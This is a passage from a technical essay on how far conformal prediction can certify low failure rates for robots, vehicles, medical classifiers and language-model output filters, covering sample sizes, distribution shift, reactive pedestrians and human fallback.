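An engineer who collects the minimum therefore has more than a one-in-three chance of deploying a system that misses its target. In about one draw in twenty, the true miss rate is more than three times α. Reducing the chance of missing the target to 5% requires n to be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α), which is about 3/α.

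| Permitted miss rate (α) | Smallest n with a finite threshold | Chance of missing the target at that n | n for 95% confidence | The same, using the second-largest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 99 | 37% | 299 | 473 |
| 10⁻³ | 999 | 37% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 999,999 | 37% | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million |

The last column matters because the largest score in a big dataset may come from a faulty record. Kläs and colleagues assumed in their stop-sign example that 0.1% of labels were wrong. At that rate, three million examples include about 3,000 wrong labels, and one of them will probably set the threshold, which would make the prediction sets enormous. Discarding the largest score allows for only one faulty record and already requires over 50% more data.

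Conformal prediction does not need less data than plain testing to support a low failure rate. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) compares conformal prediction's single-calibration guarantee with an ordinary confidence interval for a failure rate. The interval estimates how often a fixed event happens, while the conformal method adjusts its sets to the calibration data, making them larger when the model performs poorly on them. If no informative set meets the target, the method can meet it only by returning every possible answer. At strict targets, both methods rely on counting rare events, and showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below α takes about 3/α independent cases without a failure.

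### What safety fields require

In their guidance, American and European aviation regulators limit the probability of a failure that would destroy an airliner to about one in a billion per flight hour. The strictest level in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, requires a dangerous failure rate below one in a hundred million per hour for functions that run continuously. Self-driving cars are usually compared with human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark.

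| Field | Rate | Operation without a failure needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 3 billion hours |
| Strictest level of IEC 61508 | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours |
| Deaths in American road traffic | 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile | 275 million miles |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. Ten thousand machines running day and night would need 34 years to accumulate that many hours, and a single failure would extend the test. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued more generally in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method can feasibly establish such rates for software. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, still require excessive testing.

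Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly write in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirements for the most critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that a rigorous demonstration is usually missing. In a standard Bayesian calculation that treats every failure rate as equally likely at first, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only a one-half chance of running for another t hours without failing. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give even odds of another thousand and provide very little evidence about the next million. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

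According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest level, although another part states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

Driving is the most hopeful of the three cases. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 self-driving cars, running around the clock at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A fleet of 5,000 would take three months. But those miles would have to pass without a death, and even then they would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Estimating a death rate similar to the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. After a major software update, it is also unclear how many of the earlier miles still count.

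Calibration can still support miss rates that are useful for a component. A company with 3,000 independent labelled cases can support a miss rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence, and one with 30,000 can support 0.01%. Numerically, these rates are six and five orders of magnitude above the aviation figure, which is in different units.

### From steps to trips to fleets

A conformal guarantee usually applies to one prediction, while safety targets apply to hours, miles or years. Suppose a robot's prediction set has a 95% chance of containing the truth at each step, and a trip takes 100 steps. If misses are independent, about 0.6% of trips (0.95¹⁰⁰) have no misses. Without independence, that share could be as high as 95%, if all the misses fall on the same 5% of trips, or as low as zero, if every trip has exactly five.

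Tabbara and colleagues faced this problem with their simulated overtaking car. Their first guarantee covers one step at a time, with a 6% miss rate, and a run can last 200 steps. If the misses were independent, fewer than one in 200,000 full-length runs would have no misses. This is another reason for their second certificate, which covers whole runs.

Calibrating on whole trips avoids the multiplication, but then n is the number of trips. A hundred recorded trips of 100 steps each contain 10,000 predictions but provide only 100 calibration examples. Tabbara and colleagues took only one calibration example from each run even for their step-by-step guarantee. They simulated 10,000 runs and kept one randomly chosen state from each.

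The same arithmetic applies to a fleet. A warehouse company whose robots make 1,000 trips a day, with a miss rate of 1% per trip, should expect ten misses a day, or 3,650 a year. Reducing that to one a year requires a miss rate of about 2.7 per million trips. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes about 1.1 million recorded trips, which is every trip the fleet makes in three years.

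Most misses don't lead to a strike, so the company might prefer to test for strikes directly. The tolerable rate in the warehouse example was one strike per million hours, or one per ten million trips if a trip lasts six minutes. To show that it meets this rate, the company would need 30 million trips without a strike, which would take 82 years at 1,000 trips a day.

### Multiplying safeguards

An engineer who defends a 1% guarantee would reply that nobody expects the prediction set to reach one in ten million alone. A strike requires several things to go wrong together, and a safety case divides the target among them, as in the fault trees described earlier. Suppose the predicted region fails to contain the person on 1% of trips, the laser scanner fails to detect the person on 1%, and the bumper switch fails to stop the robot on 1%. If these failures are independent, all three happen together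 on

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

of trips. The engineers can support each 1% with 299 tests that produce no failure, so about 900 tests take the place of three million. (The three confidence limits each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is somewhat lower.) This is a strong argument, and much of safety engineering depends on it.

It also depends heavily on independence. Suppose that on one trip in 1,000, thick dust blinds the camera and the scanner and jams the bumper switch. Each safeguard can still have an overall failure rate of 1%, with dust causing a tenth of its failures. But all three fail together on at least one trip in 1,000, which is at least a thousand times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their failure rates. If the engineers assume nothing about how the failures are related, they can conclude only that all three fail together on at most 1%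 of trips.

Developers could test whether two components fail independently, but they would have to look for joint failures, which are the rare events they hoped to avoid counting by assuming independence. Butler and Finelli raise this objection in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* against having separate teams write several versions of a program in the hope that the versions will not fail on the same input. They argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at very high reliability, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. The objection probably applies more strongly to two neural networks trained on the same recordings, because their training data has the same gaps. It is weaker for a camera and a mechanical switch, which have less in common, although they may share a power supply and brakes.

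Engineers can do without independence by measuring each safeguard on the cases where the previous one failed:

P(both fail) = P(camera fails) × P(scanner fails | camera fails).

Supporting a 1% rate for the second factor requires 299 cases in which the camera failed and the scanner did not. If the camera fails on 1% of trips, finding that many cases takes about 30,000 trips. Testing the two together for a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000 also takes about 30,000 trips, so splitting the problem in two does not reduce the number of trips needed.

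Engineers can collect rare cases faster when they can produce them on purpose. They can fill a test hall with dust, or dress a mannequin in a colour that the camera is known to miss, and collect 299 camera failures in a week. Luo and colleagues similarly calibrated their driver alert only on dangerous episodes. The engineers then have enough data, provided that the staged camera failures resemble those that will happen in the warehouse.

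## Whether conditions in use match conditions at calibration

All calibration data, not just staged failures, must resemble the cases the system meets in use, or exchangeability fails. But a robot may still be at work years after its engineers recorded their last calibration trip, and by then the warehouse may have changed. The robot may itself have changed conditions there, since people walk differently around a machine that drives differently. Somebody may also be looking for situations in which the robot fails.

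### When the world changes

Suppose 10% of the calibration trips took place in poor light. The predicted regions contained the person on 98% of the trips in good light and 68% of those in poor light, so overall coverage was 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.68 = 95%. In December, half the trips take place in poor light. Coverage drops to 0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.68 = 83%, even though the robot and the people behave the same as before in each kind of light.

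Such losses also occur in real data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, tested 90% intervals on Australian electricity usage data. The coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below 90% over a substantial stretch of the data.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, had a similar result with share prices. They predicted each day's volatility, measured as the square of the day's relative price change, and refitted the model and recomputed the threshold daily from the previous 1,250 trading days. Coverage over two-year windows still strayed far from the 90% target, and for the mortgage company Fannie Mae the intervals failed during the 2008 financial crisis. Keeping the calibration data recent is therefore not enough if conditions change faster than the data turn over. (They chose the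 four stocks in their charts, out of 12, because the ordinary method clearly failed on them, so the charts don't indicate how common such failures are.)

A change of source can also break a guarantee, as in most of Kotte's transfers of language models from one dataset to another.

### Reweighting the calibration data

Engineers who know how the mix of conditions has changed can correct for it. In December, 50% of trips are in poor light, compared with 10% in the calibration set, so the engineers give each poor-light calibration trip a weight of 5 (50/10) and each good-light one a weight of 0.56 (50/90). They add the new trip's own weight to the total, treating its error as infinite, and then choose the threshold so that trips with errors up to that size carry 95% of the total weight. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019).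 If the weights are exact, average coverage in December is at least 95% again.

Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the threshold rises when harder inputs become more common and falls when easier ones do. An engineer who wrongly concludes that the lighting has improved will therefore shrink the regions. Barber and colleagues note that correcting for a shift that never happened voids the guarantee, even if the data are exchangeable.

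Reweighting also assumes that the distribution of answers for a given input has stayed the same, a condition that Angelopoulos and colleagues include in "covariate shift". If December also brings temporary staff who walk faster, the weights correct only for the change in light. Engineers can estimate the weights from unlabelled recordings, but they need labelled ones to discover that people walk faster. A related method handles the reverse situation, such as when a disease becomes more common but looks the same on a scan.

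Weights also cannot make up for missing data. *KMM-CP* (2026) requires that any input that can occur in use must also have been possible at calibration. For example, if nobody rode a scooter during calibration, the data contain no scooter trips to weight more heavily.

Uneven weights make the calibration set less informative. Of the 1,000 calibration trips in the example, the 100 in poor light now carry half the total weight, and by a standard formula for effective sample size, the whole set is equivalent to about 360 equally weighted trips. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) argues that some theoretical bounds exaggerate this loss. In its example, one group of inputs gets a weight of 21 and all others about 0.99. Bounds that depend on the largest weight effectively divide the size of the calibration set by 21. But for the weights to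 average 1, only about one calibration case in 2,000 can belong to that group, and by the same formula 1,000 cases are still equivalent to about 800 equally weighted ones.

### Bounding the lost coverage

Barber and colleagues don't try to undo the shift. They limit how much coverage it can cost. The engineer fixes a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each calibration example in advance, usually lower for older ones. Let d_i measure how much the distribution of the whole sequence of cases changes if the new case and example i trade places. The measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Coverage then falls below 1 − α by at most

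(w_1 · d_1 + … + w_n · d_n) / (1 + w_1 + … + w_n).

If the data are exchangeable, every d_i is zero and no coverage is lost. The bound also applies to ordinary conformal prediction, which is the case where every weight is 1. For independent cases, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distribution of example i and that of the new case. If that distance is never more than 0.02, ordinary conformal prediction loses at most 4 percentage points of coverage. A sharper version of the bound compares only the prediction errors, so a change that doesn't affect them, such as a new colour of paint on the shelves, doesn't lower the guaranteed coverage.

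Suppose the robot makes one recorded trip a day and the distribution drifts by 0.001 a day. With 1,000 equally weighted trips, the bound allows a coverage loss of 67 percentage points, which is too large for the bound to be useful. If each trip instead gets 5% less weight than the next day's trip, the possible loss is under 4 points. But the weights and the 1 in the denominator then add up to only about 20, so the new case makes up about 5% of the total, and no α below 5% gives a finite threshold. Guaranteeing a low miss rate therefore requires many old examples, which drift makes misleading.

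Weighted intervals kept coverage close to 90% on the electricity record. But the distances d_i are generally unknown, and Barber and colleagues say that anyone who uses the method implicitly assumes their weighted sum is small.

### Correcting after each miss

Gibbs and Candès give up on assumptions about the data altogether. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, replaces the fixed α with a value α_t that changes after every prediction:

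α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set at step t missed the truth and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, the values in their experiments, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α_t holds steady only if one prediction in ten misses.

The proof is short. If α_t falls below 0, the procedure returns every possible answer, which cannot miss, so α_t goes back up. If it rises above 1, the procedure returns the empty set, which always misses, so α_t comes down. It can therefore never move more than γ outside the range from 0 to 1. The total change in α_t equals γ times the difference between the permitted and the actual number of misses, so that difference is limited too. After T predictions, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

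(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

If α_1 = 0.10, this comes to 181/T. The miss rate could be 18 percentage points too high after 1,000 predictions, and the limit shrinks to one point only after 18,100. In practice the method did much better. In the charts of the four stocks, coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from independent misses at a rate of 10%, and Gibbs and Candès report good results on all 12.

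*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) points out that the updates depend only on the sequence of hits and misses. The theorem holds regardless of which cases the misses fall on, or whether they all come in the same week. Suppose conditions in the warehouse change overnight and the predicted regions start to fail on every trip. Starting from α_t = 0.10, the procedure can record 23 misses in a row before it returns the whole warehouse as its region. After a quiet period of 400 hits in a row, α_t is 0.30, so the robot enters the bad period with smaller regions and can miss 67 times in a row. A larger γ would shorten the run, but the regions would then swing between too small and too large.

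Every correction also depends on somebody noticing a miss that has already happened. In pedestrian prediction this is often acceptable, because a person's true position is known within seconds and most misses hurt nobody. If the miss is an undetected tumour, the correction may come months later, and it helps only other patients.

Researchers have tried to control coverage over shorter periods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) says that the 2021 result on this subject relies on three assumptions that can't reasonably be expected to hold in practice: the size of the shift is known, the data come from a hidden Markov model, and nobody refits the predictor. Its own bound needs none of these, but turning that bound into a coverage rate still requires a smoothness assumption. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) still describes the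 original method's guarantee as one of long-run coverage.

### When the system changes the people around it

The collision bound worked out earlier assumed that pedestrians do not react to the robot. If they do react, each new radius changes the behaviour it was calibrated on. Suppose engineers record people near a slow, cautious car and find that a radius of 0.5 metres is large enough. With so small a radius, the car drives faster and passes closer. People now step aside, which the predictor did not forecast, and the correct radius becomes 0.8 metres. But a car that uses 0.8 metres keeps its distance, so people react less and the radius is larger than necessary.

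Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, limit how much people's behaviour can change from one plan to the next:

1. Start with a radius r_0 that is large enough to be safe, and plan a route with it.
2. Drive the route many times, record how people walk, and compute the conformal threshold q_j for this plan, with a margin for an unlucky sample.
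3. Choose a new radius that covers q_j plus the furthest that people's paths could shift in response to the new plan.
4. Plan again with the new radius, and repeat.

Step 3 depends on two sensitivity constants. One, β, limits how far a person's path can move for each unit of change in the car's controls. The other, L, limits how much the planner changes the controls for each metre of change in the radius. Their product κ is therefore the number of metres a person's path can move per metre of change in the radius, and the new radius must satisfy

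r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ · |r_{j+1} − r_j|.

When q_j is smaller than r_j, the smallest solution is (q_j + κ·r_j)/(1 + κ). With r_0 = 2 metres, q_0 = 0.8 metres and κ = 0.5, the new radius is 1.2 metres. Shrinking the radius from 2 to 1.2 metres could move people by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 metres, and adding this to q_0 gives 1.2 metres.

The chance of a collision under the next plan is then at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ over the recorded walks, provided the planner finds a route. This guarantee covers only one update at a time. At δ = 0.05, the chances of an unlucky sample add up to 100% over 20 updates, so the theorem gives no assurance that all 20 plans are safe.

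The safe start is an assumption. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say engineers can typically choose a radius large enough for any permitted plan. That is plausible on an open road, but in a crowd such a large radius may leave no route. The constants are a bigger difficulty, because they exist only if people react smoothly. A slightly faster car may make someone at the kerb wait instead of cross, changing that person's path by several metres.

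Even where β exists, the value given by its formula grows exponentially with the length of the trip and, by the paper's own account, can be far too cautious. In the paper's car example, if distances are in metres and times in seconds, the formula gives about 190 metres of pedestrian movement for each metre per second of change in the car's speed, even counting only positions at least 0.8 metres apart. But the simulated pedestrian can walk only about 7.5 metres in the five seconds available. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the constants from data instead, which adds another chance of error to δ.

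In that example, the pedestrian moves away from the car, more strongly the closer it is, and the predictor deliberately ignores this. The target was 90% coverage, with 1,000 runs per update. The radius shrank from its large starting value to about 0.78 metres, and coverage and safety both stayed on target. When the researchers recalibrated without the allowance for people's reactions, coverage dropped to near zero in the early rounds and recovered once the radius settled. With a fixed radius of about 0.54 metres, based on old data, it collapsed to near zero. (Many of these misses may have been harmless, since the pedestrian was stepping away from the car.)

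The second test flew a small drone among five others, with 200 calibration flights per update. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one update and about 1.02 after five. At the first update, the calibration flights alone supported a radius of about 1.31 metres, and the rest of the 3.82 was an allowance for the other drones' reactions. Coverage stayed above 90% and there were no collisions.

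The absence of collisions is weak evidence for the method, because the three simpler methods had none either. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions, so those drones reacted little to the changes of plan. The paper also sets κ to 0.6, while its proof that the radius settles down requires κ below 1/3. It calibrates each of the five drones separately at 90% and uses the largest threshold, which it says covers all five at once. In the worst case, the five 10% miss rates add up, so the guarantee for all five together is only 50%. Taking the largest error over the drones in each flight, as Lindemann and colleagues did with pedestrians, would have avoided this problem.

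### Recalibrating until nothing changes

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, take a simpler approach to the same problem. They run the system, recalibrate, move the radius most of the way to its new value, and repeat until the radius barely changes. At that fixed point, the radius produces the behaviour on which it was calibrated, so the usual guarantee applies. The guarantee does not cover earlier rounds, whereas Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues have one for each round.

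The process converges if calibration followed by planning always shrinks a change in behaviour. Binny and Dixit argue that under mild assumptions the calibration step doesn't enlarge a change. But a small change in behaviour can shift a percentile of the errors a lot. Suppose predictions are off by 0.5 metres on 90% of walks and by 2 metres on the other 10%. If the second group grows to 11% of walks, the average error rises by 0.015 metres, while the 90th percentile can jump from 0.5 to 2 metres.

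Tests of the method used simulated vehicles that had to cross each other's paths. All the conformal methods had the same total number of calibration runs.

| Method | Collisions | Prediction misses | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, 15% misses permitted | | | |
| No conformal prediction | 43% | – | 57% |
| One calibration | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
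| Repeated, with retraining | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97% |
| Three vehicles, 10% misses permitted | | | |
| No conformal prediction | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, with retraining | 0% | 7.1% | 97% |

A single calibration made the vehicle too cautious in one setting, where it sometimes got stuck. In the other, it left the vehicle's regions far too small, and they missed four times as often as permitted. Engineers therefore cannot assume that ignoring people's reactions errs on the safe side. With three vehicles, the radius began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued the repeated calibration past its stopping point. They conclude that the fixed point was unstable, so a radius that had almost stopped changing would not necessarily remain stable.

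### Synthetic data for conditions nobody recorded

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, consider a world that changes on its own. They assume the robot can observe a quantity, such as traffic density, that indicates how conditions differ. A generative model trained under several conditions produces synthetic prediction errors for the present one, and the robot calibrates on those. Because the synthetic errors don't perfectly match the real ones, the robot adds a margin that depends on the distance between the two.

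Rahaman and colleagues say that nobody can know this distance without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few recordings made under the new conditions or, if there are none, from the most similar conditions on record. The estimate therefore depends on the new conditions not being too unusual, although the theorem does not.

The test simulated a two-lane corridor with two other agents in ten environments, half of which the generative model had not seen in training. With calibration data from one fixed environment, the robot often violated the safety distance when it planned its whole route at the start. Synthetic data without the margin still led to violations, but adding the margin made safety near perfect, and coverage met the 90% target in all ten environments. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even when coverage was poor, which suggests that some of the safety in such systems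 comes from frequent correction rather than from the prediction regions.

With 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors, each planning step took under half a second. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but their simulated vehicle moves in steps of an eighth of a second. They leave for future work the case where other agents react to the robot.

### When someone chooses the inputs

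An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them at random. If the prediction sets miss the truth in 5% of cases, an attacker who can find those cases will use only those, and coverage on the attacker's inputs may be zero while average coverage over ordinary users is still 95%. Reweighting would require knowing the attacker's distribution of inputs, which changes whenever one of the attacker's methods stops working. The coverage-gap bound still holds but is uninformative, because the distances in it are close to their maximum of 1.

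Adaptive conformal inference keeps its long-run guarantee even against an attacker, since the proof allows any sequence of cases. But it keeps the average error rate down by returning larger and larger prediction sets, so an attacker who cannot cause harm can still make the system useless for everyone else.

Some methods enlarge the prediction set so that coverage holds for every version of an input within a fixed distance of the original. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues adapted their allowance for people's reactions from this idea. These methods work against an attacker who can alter an image only slightly, but someone who writes an entirely new prompt is not limited to small changes. Even for images, an engineer has to justify the chosen distance by what an attacker could do, which can't be learned from calibration data.

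### Who has to check the new assumption

Each remedy replaces exchangeability with a condition that somebody else has to vouch for.

| Remedy | What it proves | What needs checking | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Average coverage for the new mix of inputs | The weights, and that answers for a given input are unchanged | The operator, with labelled cases from the new conditions |
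| Coverage-gap bound | A limit on lost coverage | How fast conditions drift | Nobody directly, so an expert must defend a figure |
| Adaptive conformal inference | A long-run miss rate near α | That true answers arrive promptly and a run of misses is tolerable | The operator and the safety assessor |
| Bounded policy updates | A collision limit for the next plan | The first radius and the sensitivity constants | The manufacturer, in trials with people |
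| Repeated calibration | Coverage at the fixed point | That the process has settled and stays settled | The developer, by continuing to calibrate |
| Synthetic data with a margin | Coverage up to a given distance from the synthetic data | That distance under present conditions | The operator, with recordings from those conditions |

Several of these checks require labelled cases from the place and time of use. An operator with enough of those cases could simply recalibrate. The remedies therefore matter most when labelled cases are scarce, which is also when the remedies' assumptions are hardest to check.

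Detecting a large loss of coverage takes far fewer cases than repairing it. If the warehouse company labels 100 trips a month and investigates whenever ten or more are misses, it will detect December's 17% miss rate about 98% of the time and have a false alarm in about 3% of months at the original rate of 5%. Small miss rates are much harder to monitor. To detect a doubling from 0.1% about as reliably, the company would need about 15,000 labelled trips, and by then the robots would have missed about 30 people.

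## Whether the covered event is the harm

A guarantee can hold in use, for the right group and with enough data, and still concern the wrong event. The theorem applies to whatever the engineers scored at calibration, such as whether a region contained a pedestrian or whether a classifier flagged a reply. Whether anyone gets hurt also depends on what happens next:

P(harm) = P(miss) · P(harm | miss) + P(no miss) · P(harm | no miss).

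A coverage guarantee limits only P(miss). That is enough for the warehouse robot because the geometry behind its collision bound makes the last term zero. Few other applications have a comparable reason for that term to be zero.

### Harmful replies that a classifier passes

People cannot read every reply that a language model writes, so engineers may calibrate on a classifier's verdicts instead, much as Kang and colleagues used their guardrail's score. Let c be the certified limit on the share of replies that the classifier flags, and let m be the share of all replies that are harmful although the classifier passes them. The classifier either flags or passes each harmful reply, so

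true rate of harm ≤ c + m.

The certificate does not bound m. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineers certify a flagged rate of at most 0.1%. Reviewers then read 2,000 of the passed replies and find 20 harmful ones, or 1%. The true rate of harm could be about 1.1%, eleven times the certified figure. More calibration prompts would make c more precise but would not change m.

Estimates of m based on the classifier's benchmark accuracy can be far off when the same classifier also filters the replies. Suppose a prompt elicits harmful replies 90% of the time. The classifier catches 90% of these and passes every harmless reply, and the system retries until a reply passes. Of 100 first attempts, 10 are harmless, 9 are harmful but pass, and 81 are retried with the same odds. So 9 of every 19 delivered replies, or 47%, are harmful, and the classifier flags none of them.

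The engineers can estimate m by having people label a random sample of the replies that users receive. If none of 3,000 sampled replies is harmful, m is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. The number of human labels then limits how strong the safety claim can be, however many replies the classifier has checked.

### Equal coverage, unequal harm

Coverage also doesn't measure how much harm a miss does. Suppose two networks each screen 10,000 photographs of skin conditions, 100 of which show melanoma, and each network's prediction sets omit the true diagnosis 500 times. Suppose also that missing a mild condition does 1 unit of harm and missing a melanoma does 1,000.

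| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 95% | 95% |
| Mild conditions missed | 500 | 450 |
| Melanomas missed | 0 | 50 |
| Total harm | 500 | 50,450 |
| Average harm in the worst 5% of cases | 1 | 100.9 |

Risk control can account for how serious each miss is. The engineers divide the losses by 1,000, so that a missed melanoma counts as 1 and a missed mild condition as 0.001, and choose a limit α on the average loss. With α = 0.001, network B would need larger sets, because its average loss is about 0.005. But this limit allows 10 missed melanomas among the 10,000 patients, a tenth of the melanomas present. A smaller α requires more data, because risk control also needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases.

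Someone also has to decide that missing a melanoma is 1,000 times worse than missing a mild condition, and that nothing worse can happen. Without a maximum loss or some other assumption about the losses, a finite sample can't bound the average loss, because a rare loss missing from the sample could be large enough to dominate the average.

Engineers can also limit the tail of the losses instead of their average. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure used by Kiyani and colleagues, the level that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. At α = 0.05, this level is zero for both networks, because each causes harm in only 5% of cases. The average loss over the worst 5% of cases distinguishes them, as the last row of the table shows, but engineers need many severe cases to estimate it well.

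Severe cases are scarce in practice, which can make limits on severe errors hard to certify. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) builds prediction sets that target these errors directly. It reports that the method certified an overall 5% limit on them in two of three medical imaging settings and a 1% limit in none. After the correction for testing many claims at once, the 1% limit would have required more severe cases than the datasets contained, even if the method had made no errors on them.

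### Coming close to every reachable state

In control engineering, an outcome outside the predicted region can be far from it, even if such outcomes are rare. A system's reachable set contains every state it can be in after a time T, given its possible starting states. Engineers can simulate the system from random starting states, draw a region around the endpoints and check that the region avoids every obstacle. A conformal region might contain 99.9% of endpoints but leave out a narrow branch of the reachable set where a drone overshoots its landing pad by ten metres.

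In July 2026, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, worked out when covering most of the probability also means coming within a distance r of every reachable state. They need three conditions:

- The starting set has no thin spikes. Every point in it belongs to a ball of some fixed radius that fits inside the set.
- Trajectories separate at a limited rate. After time T, two of them are at most e^(LT) times as far apart as they were at the start, where L is a constant of the system.
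- The sampling neglects no part of the starting set. Its density is everywhere at least a fraction ρ of the density under uniform sampling.

Write k for the number of state variables and R for the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. For distances r that are not too large, a random endpoint then falls within r of any given reachable state with probability at least

ρ · (r / (2R · e^(LT)))^k.

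If the true state has probability at least p of falling within a distance r of each reachable state, then a prediction region that is more than r away from any one of them misses at least p of the probability. A region that misses less than p must therefore come within r of every reachable state, so a planner that adds a margin of r around it avoids all of them, however improbable they are.

This requires very high coverage. The table assumes uniform sampling, 95% confidence, R = 1, r = 0.1, LT = 1 and the same scale for every state variable. The third column applies to any region that contains all the sampled endpoints. With fewer samples than the last column shows, every method fails too often on at least one system that meets the conditions.

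| State variables | Missed probability must be below | Samples that are enough | Samples needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3,000 | 163,000 | 210 |
| 4 | 1 in 8.7 million | 3.4 billion | 39,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 26 billion | 58 trillion | 7.3 million |

Liu and colleagues say their two limits on the number of samples match up to logarithmic factors, but this leaves out constants that grow with the number of variables. A drone's position and velocity alone make six variables, and at six the limits differ by a factor of about eight million. Even the lower limit grows about 185-fold with every two variables added.

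They also simulated robot arms and measured how quickly the error in the estimated set shrank as they added samples. On the fitted trend, halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples with four state variables and 65 times as many with eight. When an algorithm chose starting states likely to reveal new parts of the set, these factors fell to about 7 and 23, so choosing starting states well helps, but systems with many state variables still need many more samples.

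The theory covers systems with a fixed controller or none, but not systems whose control inputs can vary. A robot that bumps into things would presumably break the second condition, because contact changes its motion abruptly. Liu and colleagues suggest using known physics, such as conservation of energy, to reduce the number of samples. That seems more promising than raising coverage from 99.9% to the levels in the table.

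### Errors passed to the fallback

A system can also reach a low error rate by abstaining, and as the abstention floor implies, a weak model has to abstain often. Somebody else must then handle those cases. If the system abstains on a fraction a of cases, errs on a fraction e of those it answers, and the fallback errs on a fraction h of those it receives, then

total error rate = (1 − a) · e + a · h.

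A system with a low certified error rate can still increase total errors if the cases it passes to a human reviewer are also harder for the reviewer. Suppose the system answers 60% of cases with a certified error rate of 2% and passes on the other 40%. The reviewer, working alone, would err on 5% of all cases: 1% of those the system answers and 11% of the rest. The combined error rate is then 1.2% + 4.4% = 5.6%, which is higher than the reviewer's rate alone. Applying the reviewer's 5% average to the passed-on cases would give a total of 1.2% + 2.0% = 3.2%, which is too low.

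People and models seem to find many of the same cases hard. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found that unaided people were less accurate on items for which a model produced larger prediction sets. But the overlap was incomplete. In a task of naming objects in photographs, the model's accuracy varied more across kinds of object than people's did, so a person could correct some of the model's weaknesses. The participants were members of the public doing simple tasks, and the overlap might be larger or smaller for specialists.

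Developers sometimes count errors as corrected before the fallback, such as human review, has corrected them. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) reports that on four cancer classification tasks, the prediction set contained the correct label for 79.7% of the samples the model misclassified. The paper calls these samples "rescued" because a human reviewer makes the final decision. If the reviewer picked the correct label for 70% of these samples, about 56% of the model's errors would be corrected, and the reviewer might also overrule some answers the model had got right.

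Some developers let the system act alone whenever the prediction set contains a single label. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) calls this an incorrect use of the method because coverage does not control the accuracy of single-label sets. Developers who want to automate the confident cases should calibrate the error rate among the cases the system answers and measure the reviewer's error rate on the rest.

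### What a person can do with a set

Even when a doctor sees every case, the harm depends on what she does with the prediction set. Hullman and colleagues analyse this as a decision problem with an unknown state (the diagnosis), a list of actions, a loss for each combination of state and action, and a signal such as a prediction set. They measure the value of a signal by how much it reduces the expected loss of an ideal decision maker who knows how often each signal accompanies each state.

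A calibrated probability for each diagnosis would tell such a person which action is best, provided she knows nothing relevant that the model doesn't. A prediction set does not rank its members, so she needs some further rule. Suppose a doctor initially puts the chance of eczema at 1/2, psoriasis at 1/3 and melanoma at 1/6, and a set with 95% coverage contains psoriasis and melanoma. Hullman and colleagues' strategies would lead her to different conclusions:

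- With good records, she could look up how often each diagnosis turned out to be correct when the model returned this set. Coverage is then "only indirectly relevant", because the records already reflect it.
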